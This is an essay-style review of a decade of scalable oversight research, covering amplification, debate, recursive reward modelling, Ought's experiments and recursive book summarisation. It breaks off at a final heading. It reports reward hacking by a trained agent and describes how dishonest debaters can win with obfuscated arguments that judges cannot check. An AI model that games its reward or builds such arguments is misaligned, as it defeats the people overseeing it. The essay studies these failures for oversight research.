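# What a decade of scalable oversight research has achieved

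## What was scalable oversight meant to achieve?

Scalable oversight is a group of methods for giving an AI system reliable feedback on work that people cannot easily check themselves. Developers train a language model first on a very large body of text, then by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, which requires telling good outputs from bad ones. Sometimes a program can do this, for example by running tests on a piece of code. There is no such test for a legal opinion or a safety assessment, so a person has to read it, and the person can be wrong. Researchers took up this problem under the name "scalable oversight" in 2016, and by the end of 2018 they had proposed three methods for dealing with it: amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling.

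### Learning from human judgement

All three start from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that takes actions) learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Usually the environment supplies the reward, like the score in a video game. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) instead used a reward learned from a person's choices. The person compares two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict what the person would prefer, and the agent trains on its scores. The person judges only a small share of what the agent does. Developers later applied the same procedure to language models, with pairs of answers in place of clips.

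The reward model learns what people prefer when they see an output, which can differ from what they would prefer if they understood it fully. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but systematic ones do not, because the agent searches for whatever scores well, including whatever the evaluator wrongly approves of. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from Atari games, taken from earlier work by Ibarz and colleagues. The experimenters froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed. Scoring well on the training signal without doing what was wanted is called reward hacking. Leike and colleagues suggest collecting human feedback throughout training so that a person can correct such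 tricks, but this depends on the person being able to spot them. In the Atari case, the experimenters knew that something had gone wrong because the game kept its own score.

Many tasks have no built-in score, and people are unreliable judges of the harder ones. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes this as a fundamental limitation, because people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and plenty of time. The difficulty already appears in fairly ordinary work such as fact-checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people recruited online to check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters matched the reference label 75.1% of the time, a majority vote matched it 80.6% of the time, and an AI fact-checker with a search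 engine matched it 87.7% of the time. The raters were not selected for skill at fact-checking, so the results are weak evidence about experts, but a good deal of human feedback depends on paid raters like these.

### How the meaning of the term changed

The name comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists five research problems about accidents in machine learning. One of them appears as "scalable supervision" in the abstract and "scalable oversight" in the body. The problem arises when an objective is "too expensive to evaluate frequently". In the paper's example, the designer of an office-cleaning robot would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can spend a few hours on every training example, so the designer uses quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible,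 and the robot can pass these by hiding the mess.

Amodei and colleagues mainly proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts and has to make good use of the rest. As a very simple first experiment, they suggested showing the reward on a random 10% of episodes and checking whether the agent learns nearly as fast as when it sees them all. They also mentioned giving the system rough hints about many decisions at once, and having a top-level agent delegate to sub-agents and reward them itself. In each case the scarce resource is human time. They seem to have assumed that a user who does spend a few hours checking the work reaches the right verdict.

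Once researchers dropped that assumption, the problem changed. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that with artificial general intelligence the concern shifts from saving data and human effort to staying safe, since at some point people could not tell whether the system was acting in their interest or deceiving them. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define the task as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". They note that the problem was awkward to study because no system of 2022 broadly exceeded people, and they propose experiments on tasks where specialists succeed but both the model and unaided non-specialists fail. *Confirmation bias* (2025) uses a broader definition, in which a weaker system reliably supervises a stronger one, so the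 supervisor need not be a person. The paper treats weak-to-strong generalisation as a related line of work, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels and may outperform that supervisor.

The older meaning is still in use. A survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), says scalable oversight is needed both because frequent human evaluation is expensive and because some behaviour is too complex for people to evaluate well. Others have attributed the new meaning to the old paper. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) credits Amodei and colleagues with the idea of a less capable evaluator overseeing a more capable model. Researchers at Google DeepMind coined another term, "amplified oversight", because, as Jain and colleagues explain, "scalable oversight" can also mean extending oversight to a large number of inputs.

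How much the field has achieved depends on which problem it was meant to solve. A cheap model that imitates human raters solves much of the 2016 problem, because it turns a few thousand labels into millions, but it doesn't help with the later one, because it also copies the raters' mistakes.

Both versions are about the training signal. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) asks how to provide "accurate training supervision" for tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. An accurate signal would not guarantee a well-behaved system, because an agent with a correct reward function may still fail to learn what the function rewards. Leike and colleagues treat this gap between reward and behaviour as a separate problem. Scalable oversight was meant to fix the training signal, and it is fair to judge it on that.

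### Three proposals from 2018

Suppose an AI system writes a 300-page technical report concluding that a planned dam is safe to build. On page 212, the report overstates the strength of the rock under the foundation, and the correct figure would reverse the conclusion. A competent engineer with one day to review the report will probably miss the error and approve the report, and under RLHF her approval trains the system to write more reports like it.

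Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed amplification for tasks they called "beyond human scale". The engineer asks several copies of the current model narrower questions about the report, such as whether the drilling data support the assumed rock strength, whether the load calculations follow from the design, and what would happen in a flood. Each copy needs to look at only a few pages. She combines the answers into a verdict, and the model is then trained to produce that verdict directly, without the intermediate questions. In the next round, the slightly better model helps her handle slightly harder questions. She and the copies together need to do only a little better than one copy alone, because the model can learn from any improvement. If all goes well, the final model approximates the work of an enormous team of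 copies of the engineer.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question. Here, one argues that the dam is safe and the other that it is not. They take turns making short statements, the engineer decides who won, and the winner's reward equals the loser's penalty. The system arguing against the dam therefore has a strong incentive to point her to page 212. If its opponent replies that a later appendix corrects the figure, the first system can quote the appendix to show that it doesn't. In the end, the engineer only has to check one number against one table. She never sees most of the report, and the hope is that she doesn't need to, because a strong opponent's failure to find anything worse is evidence that the pages neither side raised contain no worse problem.

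In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed, people train the helpers first. An agent A₁ learns from ordinary human feedback on a task that people can judge, such as summarising a chapter or checking arithmetic. A₁ then helps the engineer evaluate the reports written by a more capable agent, A₂. Once A₂ is good enough, it helps her evaluate A₃, and so on. Leike and colleagues describe a case similar to the dam report, in which one agent runs experiments and writes research papers while another reviews them. They point out that writing an excellent paper takes expertise and hard work, but judging one is often much easier, and peer reviewers do it routinely.

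The proposals are closely related. Christiano and Amodei co-authored the 2016 paper and both the amplification and debate papers. Irving and colleagues say they found debate while trying to understand amplification better, and Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as an instance of amplification. All the proposals rest on the assumption that a person can judge something large through judgements about small pieces of it. They differ in who finds the piece that matters. Under amplification, the engineer must think of asking about the rock, or ask something that leads there. Under debate, the opponent looks for the weak spot, which Irving and colleagues count as an advantage where people could not come up with the right questions. Recursive reward modelling needs a list of helper tasks that leaves out nothing important. If nobody assigns a helper to check geological assumptions,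 the report-writing agent can get them wrong without being penalised.

None of the papers claimed to have solved the problem. Christiano and colleagues used a hand-written program in place of the human in every experiment. They conceded that the results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", and left "a convincing demonstration to future work". Irving and colleagues based their case on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They supported it with an argument from the theory of computation, in which a simple algorithm stands in for the judge and both debaters play perfectly. They called it an empirical matter whether the claim is true of human judges in any particular setting, and worried that people might believe whatever they already wanted to hear.

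Leike and colleagues assumed that systems can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They warned readers against treating the proposal as "a plan that, when executed, achieves agent alignment". They also left open whether errors accumulate, with a small blind spot in A₁ growing larger in A₂ and larger again in A₃. The chain's reliability depends on this, and the 2018 paper suggests ways to reduce the errors but gives no evidence that they work.

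Scalable oversight was also meant to be practical. Leike and colleagues wanted a method with little or no disadvantage in price or performance compared with other ways of training agents, because developers would otherwise have a reason to skip it. Irving and colleagues likewise wanted safe approaches to be competitive with unsafe ones.

### Four levels of success

A method can therefore "work" in several senses, and it can do well in one and badly in another. It helps to distinguish four levels.

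1. Theory. An argument shows that the method gives correct feedback if certain stated assumptions hold. An example is the work of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, who designed debate rules under which an honest debater can always succeed with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with vastly more.
2. Experiment. A weaker judge reaches more correct verdicts with the method than without it. Bowman and colleagues reported a gain of this kind for people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant: they did better than the assistant alone and better than they had done unaided.
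3. Production. A developer uses the method to train models that it then deploys.
4. Beyond expert checking. The method gives correct feedback on work that no human expert could reliably check.

The early proposals aimed at level four, and the other levels count as progress only as far as they make level four more likely. Level two is limited because experimenters need to know the right answers to tell whether a judge improved, so they must choose tasks that somebody can already check. In the dam example, they would give the engineer a report with a flaw that a specialist had already found. Jain and colleagues needed reference labels from more careful human raters to show that their AI fact-checker beat ordinary raters.

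Level three is further from level four than it looks. A developer adopts a training method when it improves the product or lowers the cost, and neither requires the method to catch errors that experts would miss. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that even if amplified oversight made it possible to judge any single action of a very powerful model, judging every action that way would cost too much. Developers are therefore handing the work to cheaper AI judges, which score outputs during training and monitor for problems after deployment. According to the paper, these judges will probably be less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they oversee. But they cover far more cases than people could, which can make a model more reliable on the cases people understand. A company could train its report-writing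 model with such a judge, get more accurate arithmetic and better citations, and sell more reports without ever learning whether the judge would catch a geological error that no geologist has yet described.

Success in production also tends to mean that a model works well on average. The DeepMind paper predicts that a limited amount of expensive oversight will be enough to prevent harm in the typical case, but it does not predict this for rare failures, particularly when conditions differ from those in training. Users would notice a model that was usually wrong, but they would take much longer to notice one that was wrong once in a hundred thousand reports, in a way that took a specialist a month to find.

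Level four would also be hard to recognise. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that people by definition struggle to evaluate the tasks that call for scalable oversight, so they also struggle to verify that a method for it has worked. The paper also raises the question of what an overseer should do when a system trained this way appears to misbehave. If the model condemns a dam that every engineer considers sound, the engineers cannot easily tell whether training has failed or the model has detected a flaw they missed. Giving the evaluation to another, trusted AI system does not solve the problem, because current techniques do not make models robustly trustworthy either.

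People can eventually judge some of these cases. Christiano and colleagues note that people may be able to judge a policy after watching its effects for years, and that each new data point on the design of a transit system would take about ten years to arrive. Feedback that takes this long is far too slow for training.

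## Why were amplification and decomposition set aside?

Amplification could help a planner evaluate a new transit system without waiting ten years for feedback. The planner can ask copies of a model what the system would cost, whom it would serve badly and how often it would break down, and then weigh the answers. This works only if the question can be split into parts that separate helpers can answer, a process researchers call decomposition. OpenAI and Ought, a small nonprofit, tested decomposition between 2018 and 2021. Work on using it to train models then largely stopped, although no experiment had refuted it.

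### The 2018 training loop

Christiano and colleagues call the agent they want to train X and the human expert H. H and several copies of X working together on a question are stronger than H or X alone. Training consists of four simultaneous processes.

1. H receives a question, asks X a subquestion, reads the answer, and asks another. After a fixed number of subquestions H writes a final answer. The program records the whole exchange.
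2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict what H would ask and conclude.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. The program stores each question with its answer.
4. X learns to give those answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

H′ is meant to save human time. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning the whole task. At the start X answers at random, so H can only answer questions that need no help. X first learns to copy those answers, then becomes a useful helper.

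Amplification has no external measure of whether an answer is good. Christiano and colleagues give this as the main difference between their method and AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching ahead and learning from its own searches. The rules of chess determine who won a game, whereas in amplification the standard for a good answer is defined only by how the human, H, splits questions and combines the answers.

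The experiments used five computational puzzles. In one, X is given a rule for shuffling 64 items and must find where a given item ends up after *k* shuffles. The hand-written program that stood in for H splits this question by halving the number of shuffles. To find the position of item *x* after 40 shuffles, it queries X for the position of *x* after 20, then for where an item starting there would be after another 20. When the number of shuffles is odd, the program looks up one extra shuffle. Repeated halving soon produces questions that a couple of lookups can answer. The other puzzles included finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points and working out the value of a variable in a chain of 64 definitions.

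X learned all five puzzles, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers. Amplification needed about twice the computation per question, but it used the hand-written program only 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the puzzle, while the comparison model required tens of millions of correct examples. Accuracy on the puzzles fell slightly with each level of difficulty, because a correct answer at one level requires several correct answers from the level below.

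Natural-language tasks lack most of the features that made amplification work on the puzzles. Each puzzle can be split in an exactly correct way that the experimenters knew in advance, and a lookup correctly answers every question at the lowest level. In the dam report, by contrast, whether the foundation is strong enough depends on the load, which a different helper is checking, and the answer to either question may be an opinion. Amplification also requires X to practise on every kind of subquestion that might come up later. Christiano and colleagues could arrange this for the puzzles, and they say the designer would have to do so for realistic tasks.

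### Ought's experiments with people

Ought studied the missing half, whether people can split up real questions, under the name factored cognition. It had people act as the helpers too, because it considered the models of the time incapable of open-ended reasoning. *Factored Cognition*, Ought's list of its projects, includes several programs for splitting questions recursively and an experiment called relay programming, based on mathematical programming puzzles. Ought (2018) describes the Relay app as a way to see which strategies people come up with when they don't have to follow a question-and-answer structure.

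In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans (2020) took up the same idea to get a sense of how hard it is to solve problems by "collaborative crowdsourcing". In the discussion, a participant recalled that one problem about prime numbers had an obvious intermediate step, a fast test for whether a number is prime. Somebody could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Decomposition needs steps like this one, and it is an open question how many problems can be broken down entirely into such steps.

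In March 2019 Ought switched from asking people to complete tasks in pieces to asking them to evaluate finished answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives three reasons. Any interesting task produced an enormous tree of subtasks. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. And if an expert or a model can already produce good answers, there is little point in rebuilding that skill out of small steps, as long as somebody can judge the result.

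The new experiments set up an artificial gap in knowledge between a judge and two experts. The judge chose between two answers to a question, such as what a music critic thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters of the review. Both experts had read all of it. One was honest, and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a plausible wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions, each of which started a new round in which a different judge chose between the two experts' replies. Neither expert could misquote the review.

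After months of this, Ought wrote that it had not yet shown that the method works reliably. It had expected participants to discover good questioning strategies by playing to win, but they found tricks that suited the rules of the game and music reviews. The trees also grew too large again. One ran for more than two months without reaching a verdict, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments spread over 22 people. *Progress update October 2019*, a summary posted on a public forum, reports that more than 60 participants worked over 150 hours a week in total. Ought responded by having the two experts agree on a single branch of the tree to explore, which made the game similar to debate.

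*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports a more controlled test. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and argued for the claim using subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed. In debate, by contrast, the judge usually sees the whole exchange.

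Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With arguments two levels deep, the method classified 34 of the 49 claims correctly (69%). Only one of the 11 claims it accepted was false, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Ought had also chosen the cut-off points after seeing the data, and two other reasonable settings gave 59% and 55%, barely better than guessing. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. Ought called the result exploratory and the method brittle, which seems right. Ought also could not tell from the data whether two levels worked better than one, which mattered most because the case for decomposition rests on deeper trees handling harder questions.

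Judges accepted a false claim that a film featured a group of high-school activists, which was supported by quotations about "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The full review makes clear that the characters were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but that evidence was scattered over a long text and the rebuttal had to be a short quotation. In eight of the nine false claims accepted under one setting, judges had failed to notice that some necessary evidence was missing, which a quotation cannot show. Mistakes by the human experts who built the arguments also contributed to eight of the 12 wrongly rejected true claims.

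Ought planned to continue, and in 2020 it hoped to reach trees five levels deep and claims about entire collections of books. It then built Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find and summarise scientific papers, and Elicit became a separate company in 2023. The change probably came more from Ought's original plan than from a negative result. In 2019 Ought had said it would gradually automate its participants' work and build a platform that uses machine learning to answer open-ended questions. It had only GPT-2 then, which, with the help of Google searches, answered about 30% of a set of multi-part factual questions. On estimation problems such as the weight of all the world's beards, GPT-2 split the question the same way as a person 15% of the time. GPT-3, released in 2020, made the plan look practical. In 2022 Ought's founders argued for supervising the steps of a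 system's reasoning instead of its final results, which keeps part of the old idea.

### Summarising whole books

The largest early use of decomposition with language models came from OpenAI, where Paul Christiano and Jan Leike managed the team. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels. A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts, and the model trained on these comparisons as in ordinary RLHF.

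Decomposition saved a lot of labour. A labeller took more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks took. In the time it took to collect about 100,000 labels, labellers could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

To test the model, the researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020, which it had never seen, and paid two people to read each one and rate summaries of it from 1 to 7. This was a better design than that of many later oversight experiments, because the people who checked the outcome had read the books, unlike those who supplied the training signal. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, scores that some human summaries also received. On average, the model's summaries were still far worse than the human ones. They were better than those from a version that only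 imitated human examples, though that version had trained on much less data.

Training on the higher levels of the tree helped little. A model that trained only on the opening passages of each book and one combined summary did about as well as one that trained at every level, and the last model to train on the full tree was noticeably worse than its predecessor. Wu and colleagues could not explain this or rule out a bug. One likely factor is that labellers compared each summary with the summaries below it, not with the book, so a summary that faithfully repeated a mistake from a lower level still earned a good rating. The researchers considered letting labellers consult the original text, but the models could read only 2,048 tokens (fragments of words) at a time, and it would have complicated the labellers' task.

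The failures resembled Ought's. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model, which saw only that passage and a few earlier summaries, summarized this as a marriage proposal. A growing resentment between two characters could disappear if each sign of it was too slight to include in a chapter summary.

The project tested only part of amplification. The program decided how to split each book, so the project did not test whether a person or a model could find a good way to do it. The team also skipped the final step, in which a single model learns to do the whole job at once, because that would have required a model that could read an entire book. They had no version with direct feedback on whole books for comparison, so the experiment shows that feedback on pieces is practical and useful, but not that it is more accurate.

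### Can many small judgements add up to a large one?

Some critics doubted that better experiments would help. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a system made of well-behaved parts need not behave well as a whole. He imagined a large bureaucracy whose members each work for one day and pass notes to one another, and none of whom sees the overall picture. If the bureaucracy understands something that no member understands, the members' good intentions do not constrain what it does with that knowledge.

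Yudkowsky's example was Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced technique for training neural networks. He considered a group whose members each start the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He saw no way for them to invent the technique except by mechanically carrying out the steps of some cleverer program that they did not understand. That program would then determine what the group did, and nobody would have checked its aims.

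Christiano replied within the text. He agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole, but he thought systems go wrong because something inside them is searching for a harmful result. He planned to start with weak agents that do no such searching, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far thinking can be split up, and he hoped to settle it with "concrete, simple tasks" on which the two of them expected different results. This was a reasonable approach, but Ought's experiments were too small and noisy to settle the question.

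Yudkowsky's other main objection was about imitation. He thought the most interesting part of the proposal was that a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person. But a machine able to copy a person perfectly would already have to be extremely capable, and an imperfect copy might differ from the person in ways that nobody could detect. Christiano conceded that perfect imitation was implausible, but said his approach depended instead on a stronger overseer being able to inspect a weaker agent's reasoning, and on techniques for preventing rare, disastrous failures. He wrote that if either proved impossible he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". Neither amplification nor any of the experiments above supplied these two parts.

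John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued against decomposition on different grounds in 2022. He accepted that some problems split up well, and gave assembly lines and competitive markets as examples. But a plan that relies on decomposition to solve AI alignment has to split that problem, then each of its parts, and so on, and he argued that a single part that can't be split could make the whole plan fail. Decomposition also requires a group to succeed when no member does more than a small share of the work, so the group can't match its best member by letting that member work alone. Since the helpers in these proposals imitate people, he expected them to reproduce the failures of human organisations.

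Christiano and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argued that copies of one model, each trained only to solve the problem in front of it, would be free of the politics and conflicting interests that hamper companies. Their method also needs the group to do only slightly better than a single copy, and the trained model may learn to solve the problem as a whole, in a way quite unlike the steps that taught it. On this view the pieces do not have to stay small, because the copies improve with every round.

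Wentworth thought that shared goals would not be enough. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He also pointed to a danger specific to deep trees. A helper far down might ignore its question and return a gripping, urgent message for the person at the top. If each level passes on what it finds most persuasive, such messages will rise through the tree whether or not they are true, even when everyone is honest.

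I find the "one resistant part" argument weaker than the other objections. It counts against a plan to solve everything by decomposition, but much less against using decomposition for the questions that suit it and some other check for the rest. The point about persuasive messages applies to any system in which a summary replaces the original. Wu and colleagues' labellers had a mild version of this problem when they rewarded faithful summaries of faulty summaries.

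### Why the work stopped

Three explanations are on offer: the idea was wrong, the models were too weak, or simpler methods did better.

Ought's results are the best evidence against the idea, because its helpers were people, so GPT-2's limitations can't explain their failures. Both Ought and OpenAI also found that evidence scattered thinly over a long text gets lost when each reader sees only a fragment. That looks like a real limit, but Ought never tested an argument more than two levels deep, and OpenAI's book project used a fixed way of splitting the text that its own researchers regarded as a simplification. These experiments show that small, rigid decomposition trees do badly on dispersed evidence, but they didn't test larger or more flexible ones.

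Weak models explain much of why researchers set amplification and decomposition aside when they did. A model that only 15% of the time splits estimation problems the way a person would cannot run a tree of subquestions, and Christiano later said that decomposition work had been premature for GPT-3. If weak models were the whole reason, researchers should have returned to amplification as models improved. Models have improved greatly since 2021, but the full 2018 amplification loop has not become a standard way to train them.

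Developers probably set amplification and decomposition aside mainly because simpler methods worked. Wu and colleagues needed a tree of subtasks largely because their models could not read a whole book, and later models could. Raters could still judge most of what a chatbot wrote, so developers got large gains from ordinary feedback without using trees of helpers. Ought had already said in 2019 that it preferred models that learn a task end to end wherever somebody can evaluate the output. But the success of simpler methods on such tasks is no evidence that they would work on answers nobody can evaluate, which is the case amplification was meant for.

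### Sub-agents

Decomposition has since returned as a way of getting work done. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search, assigns parts of it to sub-agents that each read separately, and combines their reports. On Anthropic's own test of research questions, this system outperformed a single agent by about 90%, while using roughly 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic says it suits tasks with many independent parts better than most coding work.

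Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, made a stronger version of that warning in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). Its example is a request to copy the game *Flappy Bird*. One sub-agent builds a background that belongs in a different game, another builds a bird that does not match it, and the lead agent has to combine work based on two misunderstandings. The *Pride and Prejudice* example had the same problem, though these agents are far more capable than GPT-3.

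These systems differ from amplification in what they learn from. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained its Kimi K2.5 model (2026) to direct a swarm of sub-agents. Early in training, the lead agent earned extra reward for running sub-agents in parallel. Later, the reward depended increasingly on whether the task succeeded, which has to be checked from outside the tree of agents. In amplification, the tree itself produces the judgement, so training can continue where no outside check exists. Kimi's sub-agents make the model faster and more capable on tasks that developers can already score, but they do not extend the range of tasks that can be scored.

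A tree of sub-agents can still help an overseer a little. Wu and colleagues noted that a person could trace a doubtful fact in a book summary back through the lower summaries to the original passage. An overseer could do the same with sub-agents' reports. In the dam example, the engineer could open the geology sub-agent's notes and see where the rock figure came from. But she would need a reason to look there, and the lead agent might not be able to give her one, because it read only the sub-agent's report.

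Decomposition does more for oversight when it splits up the checking, as Ought began to do in 2019. In fact-checking work by Jain and colleagues (2025), for example, raters and an AI checker judged a model's answers sentence by sentence. This method cannot find what an answer left out, a weakness it shares with Ought's work with film reviews. In prover-estimator debate, also from 2025, one model breaks a claim into smaller claims and another estimates how likely each is to be true, so a second system with its own incentives examines every split.

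## Why did debate stall, and has theory repaired it?

Irving, Christiano and Amodei supported debate with a theorem in 2018. Two years later, tests with people revealed a kind of false argument that the theorem did not protect against, and most theoretical work since has tried to deal with it. That work has largely succeeded for arguments that still hold despite a few mistakes. For arguments that a single mistake would invalidate, researchers have now shown that, under their usual assumptions, no set of rules can do much better than checking steps at random.

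### The 2018 theorem

In the theorem, the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Irving and colleagues compared the questions this judge could settle under different arrangements. Alone, it can settle the questions in a class called P. If one system presents an answer with supporting evidence and the judge only has to check it, the range grows to a class called NP. This class includes large Sudoku puzzles, which may take very long to solve but are quick to check. Ordinary human feedback is roughly similar, because the system can find answers that a person could not, as long as the person can recognise a good one.

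Adding an opponent further extends the range of questions a judge can settle. Write H(q, x, y) for the judge's verdict on question q after the first debater has said x and the second has replied y. The first debater can win if there is some x that the judge accepts for every reply y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, these formulas cover every problem in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

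Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose one debater states how many primes there are below 2²⁰, which is about a million, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half in the same way. After 20 halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge does only some addition and one simple test, without looking at any of the other numbers.

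Besides perfect play, the theorem assumes that the judge gets the small questions right and that both debaters have unlimited computing power. The last assumption turned out to matter most. The opponent can always say which half of the count is wrong only because it can count the primes itself.

The paper's only experiment used a computer program as the judge. Two other programs argued about which digit a picture showed, and revealed six of its pixels one at a time. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. After a debate, it was right 88.9% of the time if the dishonest program had to name its false digit at the start, but only 74.4% if that program could change its story and the judge could settle on any wrong digit. People later exploited the same freedom to change their story.

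### Testing the rules on people

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate, so researchers had people do it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests in which people played both the debaters and the judge, largely on physics questions. The researchers watched how dishonest debaters won, changed the rules to stop them, and tried again.

Dishonest debaters at first steered the conversation away from their weak points. Barnes and Christiano responded with a fixed format, in which each side lists its claims, objects to the other's, and continues with one disputed claim. Some debaters then made only true claims that added up to a false impression, so a new rule let the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the answer. Others repeated the same question to keep the debate from ending, so the researchers began deducting a small part of a debater's score for choosing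 where to go next.

Ambiguity was harder to handle. A debater could make a vague statement and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. The remedy was cross-examination, a rule designed for AI debaters because they can be copied. The program saves a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy, which does not know which part of the argument is in dispute. A dishonest debater therefore has to settle the details in advance or risk contradicting its copy. In theory, cross-examination extends debate beyond PSPACE to a still larger class of problems, again assuming debaters with unlimited computing power.

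The scoring also had to change, because a debater could gain from overconfidence. Suppose an honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, and a dishonest one gives it 99.99%. Such claims turn out true 98 times in 100, and each time the dishonest debater looks more accurate. Barnes and Christiano therefore stopped counting wins and used a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes so heavily that honest estimates score best on average.

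### Obfuscated arguments

One tactic still worked despite these changes. Suppose a debater argues falsely that the dam is safe, using 100 sub-claims that must all be true for the argument to work. One of them is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater may still be confident that the dam is unsafe, for instance because it has learned from the records of many dams built on similar rock. But the rules require it to attack one sub-claim, and it can only pick at random. It finds the error 1 time in 100. Otherwise, the judge checks a true sub-claim and sides with the dishonest debater. If each sub-claim rests on 100 more, and only one of those 10,000 is false, the chance of finding the error falls to 1 in 10,000.

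Telling the judge that one of the 100 sub-claims must be false, without knowing which, does not help an honest critic, because a dishonest critic can say the same when the dam is safe and every sub-claim is true. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, one debater who trusts it, another who does not, and a spot check that almost always finds nothing wrong. To tell the cases apart, the judge has to check a large share of the argument, and even checking 50 sub-claims would miss the error half the time. Barnes and Christiano point out that with enough time for this kind of checking, one might as well have both debaters write out their full arguments and run a checker over them.

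Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but no known practical method can find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent that could tell which would be well on the way to factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this particular trick to work, because the judge could learn that factoring is hard and that testing for primes is easy. The physics examples worried them more. They believed they could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied, and these arguments did not look obviously different from honest ones.

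The dishonest debater can follow their recipe without knowing where the error is. It picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It argues for that sub-claim, then repeats the process further down. After many rounds it has either arrived at something true, which is easy to defend, or collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. The researchers wrote out less than half of two such arguments for comparison, and each already had about 30 claims. At the bottom of the arguments, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, so a judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater.

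Barnes and Christiano report worked examples from a small group but not the share of debates that liars won, so we cannot tell from their tests how often trained models would discover the tactic. The tests still undermine the central hope of the 2018 paper, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because they show that a debater can know a conclusion is false without being able to find the error.

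Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a complexity class called MA. MA is essentially NP with a judge who can use random checks, and it needs only one system presenting its case. The limit therefore removes most of debate's advantage in which questions it can settle, compared with having no opponent.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments small or robust enough to check in a debate. They had begun to study instead how far one could trust what a model learns from its training data, and they expected to learn more from theory and experiments with models than from further tests on people. Work on debate therefore stalled with its main theoretical promise in doubt, when models had only just become able to debate.

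### Writing out the whole argument

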